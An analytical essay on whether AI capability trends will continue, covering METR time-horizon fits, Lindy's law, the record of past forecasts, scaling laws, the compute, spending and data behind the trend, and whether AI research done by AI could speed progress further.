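METR's data have the opposite pattern, since horizons have doubled faster since 2023 than over the whole period from 2019. The fitted model allows for this because its two curves can have different slopes and reasoning adds nothing before late 2024. The theorem assumes equal slopes, so it does not explain the speed-up.

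The theorem also assumes a fixed number of curves, which is why it predicts a levelling off. Kurzweil described the same stack of S-curves but drew the opposite conclusion, because he expected new technologies to keep arriving. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau they predict will happen only if there is no further breakthrough as large as reasoning. They say the data cannot show whether one will come, and that judging this takes knowledge of the field.

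### What their error table measures

Ge and colleagues compare five curves by mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between a curve and METR's horizons. The square root of that error gives the typical gap in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Product of two S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
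| Product of two flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Product of two exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve looks far better than METR's exponential, but the comparison depends on measuring error in raw minutes. Suppose a curve misses every model's horizon by 20%. For the first GPT-4, with a horizon of 5.4 minutes, the miss is about 1 minute and the squared error is about 1. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, the miss is 35 minutes and the squared error is about 1,200. The newest model therefore counts about a thousand times as much as GPT-4, and GPT-2, with a horizon of a few seconds, hardly counts. The resulting fit mostly describes the handful of models released in 2025.

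METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts the same for every model. That suits the data better because the measurement errors are also proportional to the horizon. METR's original interval for GPT-4 was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, and its interval for GPT-5 was 68 to 281 minutes, both about a factor of two in each direction. The newest horizons are uncertain by an hour or more, so coming within 5 minutes of them is weak evidence for a curve.

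Ge and colleagues admit most of this. They say that the comparison is unfair because each method minimises a different kind of error, that their product models have more adjustable parameters than METR's line, and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. They add that nobody has validated the assumption that base and reasoning abilities multiply, and that progress surely has more than two components. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say the plateau deserves equal consideration. The title of the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, makes a stronger claim, although they still say in the abstract that they are not offering a rigorous forecast.

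### How the fitted curves fared

Before the preprint came out, METR had already measured a model above the ceiling implied by the first curve. It added Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025 with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the model was not among the 15 models in the preprint. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon is 12 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview followed in May at 17.4 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

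METR measured these later models on version 1.1, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so the comparison is not exact. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% would put it at about seven hours at most, and the whole interval for Mythos Preview lies above that.

The model that multiplies two S-curves allowed more growth. METR's seven-month trend would have taken the horizon from 173 minutes in November 2025 to about six hours in June 2026, when the model predicted the reasoning curve would bend. The reasoning term could at most double after that, and the base term had bent long before, so the ceiling would be about 12 hours. Recent models finish week-long tasks on METR's November 2026 suite. That suite has different tasks, but they would have to be very different to explain the gap between 12 hours and a week.

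### Scott Alexander and Lindy's law

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to the preprint in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees that every exponential ends, but points out that we can't predict from this when one will end. He compares the preprint with the United Nations' repeated forecasts that the decline in birth rates was about to ease, and with forecasts, made year after year, that solar power installations would level off. The forecasters were right that these trends had to slow eventually, but wrong about when.

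Alexander thinks the best way to forecast when a trend will bend is to understand what drives it. An engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay to exceed that speed. He proposes Lindy's law for someone who knows nothing about the causes. It is the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote, and gives a 22% chance that it ends within another two years.

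To see where the 22% comes from, suppose that a trend will last T years in total and that we come across it at a random moment in its life, when it is *a* years old. The fraction a/T is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the trend to last at least t more years, T must be at least a + t, which means that a/T must be no more than a/(a + t). So:

**chance of lasting at least t more years = a / (a + t)**

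If a trend has lasted a years, the formula gives a/(a + t) as the chance that it lasts at least t more. A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner. The chance of continuing is one half when t equals a, so the median is seven more years. Alexander calls this the average, but the average under this formula is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

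The answer depends heavily on when we say the trend began:

| Trend, and when it began | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in time horizons, 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 71% |
| The scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| Progress since GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 36% |
| Moore's law, 1965 | 61 years | 3% | 8% |

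The first row applies to forecasts that extrapolate a doubling time of about four months. Under Lindy's law, that trend has an even chance of ending within two years. The second row applies to forecasts that extrapolate the seven-month doubling time since 2019.

The forecast also depends on whether we measure the trend's age in years or in money spent. Genewein and colleagues estimated that spending on AI hardware grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, cumulative spending also grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year, or 6.25 in two years. If we measure age in money, Lindy's law gives the trend a 1/6.25, or 16%, chance of surviving two more years and an 84% chance of ending. The law doesn't determine which measure is right. There is reason to prefer money if progress depends on ever-larger budgets, or years if it depends on a steady supply of ideas.

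Alexander uses the law mainly to shift the burden of proof to anyone who says the trend will stop short of some level. He thinks they should either explain what will stop it or accept the default. This demand is fair, and it applies to optimists too. Suppose a forecaster's target is tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching that from 40 hours takes 5.6 doublings, which means the trend must last another 20 months at one doubling every 3.6 months, or 3.3 years at one every seven months. If the trend is seven years old, as Alexander assumes, the chances that it lasts that long are about 81% and 68%. These are reasonable starting points for premise 2 if we know nothing about the causes, but they are not close to certainty, and a more distant target would lower them.

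### What the failure of one S-curve rules out

Alexander's reply shows that one fitted S-curve was wrong, but it gives much less reason to think that growth won't follow a different one. Models can do week-long tasks, which rules out a ceiling of four or twelve hours but is little evidence against one of several hundred. If the ceiling were 200 hours, a horizon of 40 hours would be a fifth of the way up and growth would be 20% slower than before, which is about the smallest slowdown METR's data could reveal. It is therefore hard to tell from today's figures whether growth will stay exponential or level off at little more than a month of work.

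A trend can still end after people have repeatedly predicted its end too early. Alexander notes that South Korea's birth rate may finally have levelled off last year, after repeated mistaken forecasts that it would. Those mistakes were good evidence that the forecasters were bad at timing the end of the decline, even though it had to end eventually.

A forecast that growth will slow is more useful when it names a cause that people can check. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, predicted that the faster growth since 2024 would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been sped along by moving computing power into reinforcement learning, and the post argued that this extra growth would fade once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the budget. The post did not predict a plateau, and its author still put AGI only about three years away. METR's November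 estimate of the doubling time is still much shorter than the old seven months, but it neither confirms nor refutes this forecast.

### How forecasts by extension have done

We can also judge extrapolation by its past predictions. *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, a September 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser, extended METR's trend and predicted that models would be able to work autonomously on eight-hour tasks by mid-2026. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview passed eight hours by then. Schrittwieser also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. That prediction is much harder to score because the result depends on which tasks count and who grades them.

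Forecasters who expected AI to beat the trend have sometimes done worse than those who simply extended it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) revisited an argument that a huge increase in reinforcement learning might raise time horizons to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

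Cotra made the opposite mistake a few months later. In January 2026 the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40, because growth might have sped up. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra guessed that the year would end above 100 hours on tasks like METR's. By November recent models had horizons of about a working week, close to the 80th percentile of the original forecast and well below the revised one. The change of task suite makes this comparison rough, but Cotra may have revised the forecast too far in response to one surprising measurement with a very wide interval.

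Todd scored a wider range of forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. What they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18.

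Todd's forecasts from August 2025 were among the faster ones, but some were still far too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had scored 53% by the end of 2025. His forecast of a six-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 looks about right. Most forecasters expected three hours, which models reached in April.

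Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he thought AI's performance on problems with known answers might be a poor guide to its ability to make new discoveries.

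Todd's explanation of his errors partly supports extrapolation, but it also shows that forecasters have to choose which stretch of the past to extend and on what scale. In early 2025 he could not tell whether growth would stay on the faster post-2024 trend or return to the slower one, so he often forecast something in between, and growth stayed on the faster trend. He also underestimated how quickly a low benchmark score can rise. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had been thinking of the second as a rise from 10% to 12%.

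Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a less one-sided picture of an earlier period. It reports on a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 88% | 80.9% |
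| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were very close on two of the five benchmarks, underestimated progress on two and overestimated it on one. Epoch suspects they missed on Cybench partly because many of them reasoned from how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending its existing trend. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many of them had assumed it would double or triple.

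Older forecasts had a more mixed record. An analysis for the foundation Open Philanthropy looked at an AI forecasting tournament with cash prizes on the website Metaculus. It found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures.

Extensions of the trend have done much worse at predicting work inside AI companies. Naam calculated a 26.7-hour horizon for the best models of September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal research tasks. That estimate works out to about 12 minutes. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario depicting a very rapid path to AGI, overshot the companies' figures by more than a hundredfold. Todd still counts it among the most accurate forecasts, because events overall have moved 70–90% as fast as it described and Anthropic's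 revenue has exceeded its projections. Both assessments can be correct because they concern different parts of the scenario.

Most of these forecasts looked only one or two years ahead, and many of their errors have the same cause, the faster growth since 2024, so they are closer to one successful test of extrapolation than to a dozen independent ones. Skill at predicting benchmarks also doesn't show who is right about AGI. In Epoch's survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later tended to forecast slower gains on benchmarks. But Epoch points out that a person can also expect AGI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, and gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, as an example.

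## The computing power, data and money behind the trend

Good forecasts over one or two years are weak evidence that a trend will last for five. The causes of the trend are a better guide. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes growth in computing power (compute) as "the key to AI progress", and counts data and new algorithms as other crucial factors. All of these cost money, so premise 2 depends partly on how long companies can keep increasing their spending. Sarma and colleagues doubt much of AGI forecasting, but they think these inputs have predictive value because compute follows the economics of hardware and investors have their own money at stake.

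### Why steady progress needs exponential inputs

Researchers can train many models of different sizes, measure how badly each one predicts new text, and fit a formula to the results. They call the formula a scaling law. The simplest version relates a model's prediction error to its training compute, C:

**error = (k / C)^α**

Here k is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly the error falls. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. They also found exponents of about 0.076 for model size and about 0.095 for data, each taken alone.

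With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Cutting the remaining error by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

This is why steady progress may need exponentially growing inputs. Suppose a developer increases compute from 1 unit to 10 in a year, and the error falls by 11%. Adding another 9 units the next year brings compute to 19 and cuts the error by only 3%. A third addition of 9 units cuts it by less than 2%. To keep cutting the error by 11% a year, the developer has to multiply compute by ten every year.

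Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effects of size and data and added a floor:

**error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28**

N is the number of adjustable connection strengths in the model, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. The floor of 1.69 remains because no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should be about 3.2 times as large. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of the earlier Gopher, on more than four times as much data. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute as Gopher and did better on a wide range of tests.

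This formula implies that ten times as much compute, divided in the best way, removes about 30% of the error above the floor. But Chinchilla's error was only about 0.25 above the floor, so its total error would fall by about 4%.

Neither formula predicts what a model will be able to do, and small reductions in error have accompanied large gains in ability. Genewein and colleagues also point to cases where simple scaling laws break down. The scaling laws explain why developers need ever more compute for the same proportional gain in prediction, but not why time horizons double. The link between compute and horizons comes from the separate observation that, from 2019 to 2025, horizons grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year while the compute behind leading models grew somewhat faster.

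### How fast the inputs are growing

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute for the most notable models has grown by 4.1 times a year since 2010. Most of this growth came from larger supercomputers, the biggest of which have more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown by about five times a year since 2020.

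The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the industry's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A company can't outgrow the industry indefinitely. A company that started with a fifth of the world's AI compute and grew fourfold a year, while the total grew 2.6-fold, would have all of it in under four years.

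The newest chips can do more work than their raw computing power suggests. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew 2.6 times, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The added capacity also helps training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt tasks many times. But customers want the same capacity, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

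A given level of performance also gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after AI first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

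These figures track the cheapest model that reaches an old level of performance, but customers often want something newer. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by only about half in a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' greater use of tokens outweighed the lower price per token. Falling prices make existing abilities widely affordable, but they don't show that the next advance will be cheap.

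### How long the money can last

In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion. At that rate the company would spend about $40 billion in a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in this spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

In the earlier example, the forecaster's target was tasks that take a person a year. That target was 20 months away at METR's newest doubling time and 3.3 years away at the old seven-month one. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year, it would be about $400 billion a year at the first date and $3.9 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United Kingdom, at the second. One company might conceivably raise $400 billion a year, but it could hardly raise $3.9 trillion. A forecaster who assumes the slower trend therefore needs a reason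 to think that progress can continue at the same pace when spending growth slows.

The industry already depends on outside finance. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of five large cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system.

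The warning is about financial stability and is not a forecast that AI progress will slow. But a loss of confidence among lenders could slow it, because companies would have to scale back their plans even if every scaling law still held.

### Data and training tasks

Hoffmann and colleagues' result also implies a growing need for data. If model size and data should grow in equal proportion, the best amount of data rises with the square root of compute. When compute grows fivefold a year, data has to grow about 2.2-fold a year. Over five years that is 56 times as much data, and the supply of human-written text does not grow that fast.

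Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this limit fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate as they act in simulations and in the real world. They base this on their judgment of what is possible rather than on measurements. With this approach, developers would need tasks for the models to perform instead of more text.

Developers can also run short of useful training tasks. Reinforcement learning favours a model's better attempts at a task, so the model learns little if all its attempts succeed or all fail. Developers therefore have to keep finding tasks that their models complete only some of the time, along with reliable ways to score them. Long tasks provide little feedback for the computing time they use, because an agent may work for hours or days and get a single score at the end.

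The data shortage should be mildest in formal mathematics, where a proof checker can score attempts to prove any precisely stated theorem, and worse in fields where experts have to judge the results. Data limits might therefore slow progress in some fields long before others, a difference that a single trend line cannot show.

### Whether reinforcement learning gave a one-off boost

Time horizons and capability scores began to rise faster in 2024, although growth in chip sales had slowed. One explanation is that developers moved compute they already had into reinforcement learning, where it improved models more.

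Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, and its total training compute grows fourfold a year. By raising the share to 25%, it can increase its reinforcement learning compute 100-fold in one year. The next year, that compute can grow at most 16-fold, and only if the company gives up every other kind of training. After that, it can grow no faster than the total. If the rapid progress came from the rising share, progress should slow once the share stops rising.

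Even a temporary boost moves a forecast forward permanently, because the gains remain after the boost ends. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months for two years, instead of every seven, it ends up about nine times as long as it would have been. The old trend would need nearly two more years to reach the same level.

The timing gives this explanation some support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. Epoch notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. The match is loose because the April change came before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024.

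Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites a claim from early 2025 that the pace of scaling reinforcement learning could last only one or two more years. On that timeline, a slowdown would start between early 2026 and early 2027. It had not appeared by November 2026. METR's new doubling time was still about 3.6 months, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this score is above the trend set by reasoning models that came before OpenAI's Astra.

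This counts against a boost that ended after one year, but two years have not yet passed. The test is also indirect because neither figure measures how much compute companies use for reinforcement learning. The boost may have faded while something else, such as better training methods, took its place.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate how much time horizons depend on compute. In their model, a horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms, and algorithms improve because researchers have compute for experiments. Both compute and time horizons grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Together, the model and these trends imply that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

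If compute doubled every year instead of quadrupling, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale would halve, and the doubling time for horizons would rise from seven months to 14. Using OpenAI's projection of its future compute, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

The seven-year delay depends heavily on the model. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily for six years, but so did other things, including the number of researchers, so it is hard to isolate the effect of compute. The model also rules out a takeoff in which AI improves its own software without more compute. Since 2024, horizons have grown about tenfold a year while compute at the leading companies has grown roughly fourfold a year, so the earlier ratio between them has not held in the short run. It could still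 hold over a longer period if the recent speed-up was a one-off.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in such research. Cutting that to 15% reduces it a little more than fourfold, which is about a year's growth in compute at recent rates, so we would expect a delay of about a year if progress closely followed compute.

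Better algorithms may not make up for slower growth in compute, because the two may not be separate factors. Forecasters often treat them as separate and multiply them, as Genewein and colleagues do, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other research that the untested innovations added less than another tenfold.

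They found much of the missing gain when they varied the scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM design, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating from these experiments could explain a gain of about 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

Suppose, for illustration, that with C units of compute an old design has an error of C^−0.04 and a new one has an error of C^−0.05. To match the new design, the old one needs C^1.25 units, so the new design is C^0.25 times as efficient. That is a tenfold advantage at 10,000 units and a hundredfold advantage at 100 million. The algorithm is the same at both scales, so the measured progress between them comes entirely from the increase in compute.

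If most algorithmic progress is like this, a slowdown in compute would also slow what looks like a separate source of growth. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute efficiency gains largely to the accumulation of many small improvements, which could continue with less growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from small experiments, and the period they studied ends before reasoning models, so the question remains open for the methods that matter most now.

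### Whether new methods will keep arriving

The usual reply to these limits is that AI has faced them before. When larger pre-training runs brought smaller gains, developers turned to reinforcement learning and to giving models more compute for each question. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, discussing a later post by Scott Alexander, paraphrase a version of this argument: AI companies are content to scale for now, but if scaling stopped working, they would all look for something new, and that much effort should find a better approach if one exists.

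One reader thinks that companies racing to AGI are already working hard on every available approach, but expects them to put their full effort into the search for new approaches only when scaling stalls. The harder they are already working, the less effort they can add later. Settling this would require knowing how companies divide their research budgets, which they mostly keep secret.

Even if researchers have plenty of effort in reserve, the reply holds only if a suitable method exists and they find it before the old ones stop producing gains. Past changes of method offer some support, but there are only a few, and people picked them out because they worked. A new method would also have to ease the shortage of inputs. Reinforcement learning did so for a while, because it used little compute at first. But it needed a capable pre-trained model to start from, and it soon needed a lot of compute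 itself. If the next method is similar, it will produce more progress per unit of compute without removing the need for more compute.

### Bought with compute does not mean narrow

Sceptics sometimes infer that AI progress is narrow because it came from using more computing power. Dependence on computing power is relevant to premise 2: if progress depends on spending that grows fourfold a year, it will slow when that growth slows. The claim that progress is narrow concerns premise 3 and needs separate evidence about what the models can do.

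An ability can be expensive to develop and still be broad. Pre-training is extremely expensive, yet it made models better at predicting text of nearly every kind, from legal contracts to computer code. By contrast, a chess program that runs on a phone is cheap but can only play chess.

Both sides make this mistake. Evidence that models have broad abilities does not show that companies can afford to keep improving them. Current gains could also be narrow but cheap enough to continue for years, and the trend lines would then keep rising without AGI getting much closer.

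## Whether AI research done by AI will speed up the trend

Shortages of money or data would make a forecast that assumes a fixed doubling time too early, but AI research done by AI could make it too late. Research feedback is the loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. I. J. Good described its extreme form in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". AI already does much of the work of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

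### When feedback accelerates progress and when it fades

Feedback makes growth faster than exponential only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than new improvements get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

**dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ**

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is research effort. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If AI does all the research, better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting that and dividing by A gives:

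**growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)**

Here c is a constant. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. If r is above 1, the growth rate of A rises as A rises. If r equals 1, A grows exponentially, and if r is below 1, A keeps growing but its growth rate falls.

They take their values from earlier work by Ho and Whitfill on three areas of AI research, where the averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r = 1.39. They assume that software quality now doubles every 4.5 months. The table compares that case with one in which λ is half as large.

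| | r = 1.39 | r = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 10.6 months |
| Ninth doubling | 2 weeks | 25 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 9 years |
| Pace of progress afterwards | 11 times the original | a seventh of the original |

With a constant doubling time, nine doublings would take a little over three years. In the accelerating case, AI would progress as much in about five weeks as it does in a year at today's pace.

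The data are too uncertain to show which case is closer to the truth. Central estimates of r for the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one to 0.38. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from compute. If half the measured progress did, r would fall from 1.39 to about 0.69, as in the fading case. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias but give reasons why r might be higher. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and a brilliant AI researcher may achieve more than any number of mediocre ones.

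### Experiments, waiting and the work left to people

The table assumes that progress depends only on research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million AI researchers, if expert-level systems need as much computing power as today's. The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that takes a person a working day, so the middle estimate is 20 million. But these AI researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments.

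How much this matters depends on whether researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. If they can, a fixed supply of chips can support a lot of progress. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has the data to tell which is the case.

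Work that AI can't yet do imposes another limit. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people take as long as before on the rest, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. At 26%, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.35 times. For research to go ten times as fast, people would also have to get through the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast. AI does help with that remainder, so the total speed-up can be higher than 1.35 times, but it still depends heavily on how quickly people get through the work they supervise closely.

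Training also takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "generation time" to mean how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Suppose each new generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and takes a year to build, and automation cuts the building time to three months but no further. Growth speeds up during the change, from one doubling a year to four, and is then exponential at the faster rate. Ord thinks such a minimum is likely because some steps take a certain amount of time however good the researchers are. A large training run, for instance, can take three months or more. He expects any intelligence explosion to level off eventually, as AI approaches some limit on what software or hardware can do.

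On this account, research feedback could bring AGI much sooner without producing the runaway growth in the equation. A forecaster would then need to know how short the generation time can get, which the current trend line does not show.

### How efficiently a model chooses experiments

If chips for experiments are scarce, an AI researcher that needs fewer experiments helps as much as extra chips would. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended problems typical of work at leading AI companies. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same coding agent always wrote and ran the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each run ended after 40 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or 120 hours of clock time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best attempt on each problem as the standard.

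A researcher who reaches the expert's score with half the compute counts as twice as efficient. By that measure, Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The scores that models reached by the end of their runs showed no such change and kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Models have become much quicker at matching a good expert result, while the quality of their final results has improved at the old pace. Faster matching helps a company that is short of chips, but it helps less if progress depends on finding results that experts would have missed.

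TasteVal gives the model a problem to solve, but researchers also have to decide which problems are worth solving, and models seem weaker at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time about which of two safety proposals was better, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another researcher. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents' proposals matched the broad directions that research communities later took but did much worse on concrete approaches.

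### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

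METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the assessment, gives the rates as about 29 points a year and about 15. The earlier period falls almost entirely within the faster growth that Epoch found from April 2024, so this speed-up is in addition to the one Epoch found. When the index is converted to time horizons, doubling the points gained each year halves the doubling time, which would halve the forecast time until AGI.

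Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

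The speed-up is hard to see from outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. Only the unreleased models rule out that explanation. METR's time horizons, which rely mostly on released models, do not show the doubling time halving over the same year.

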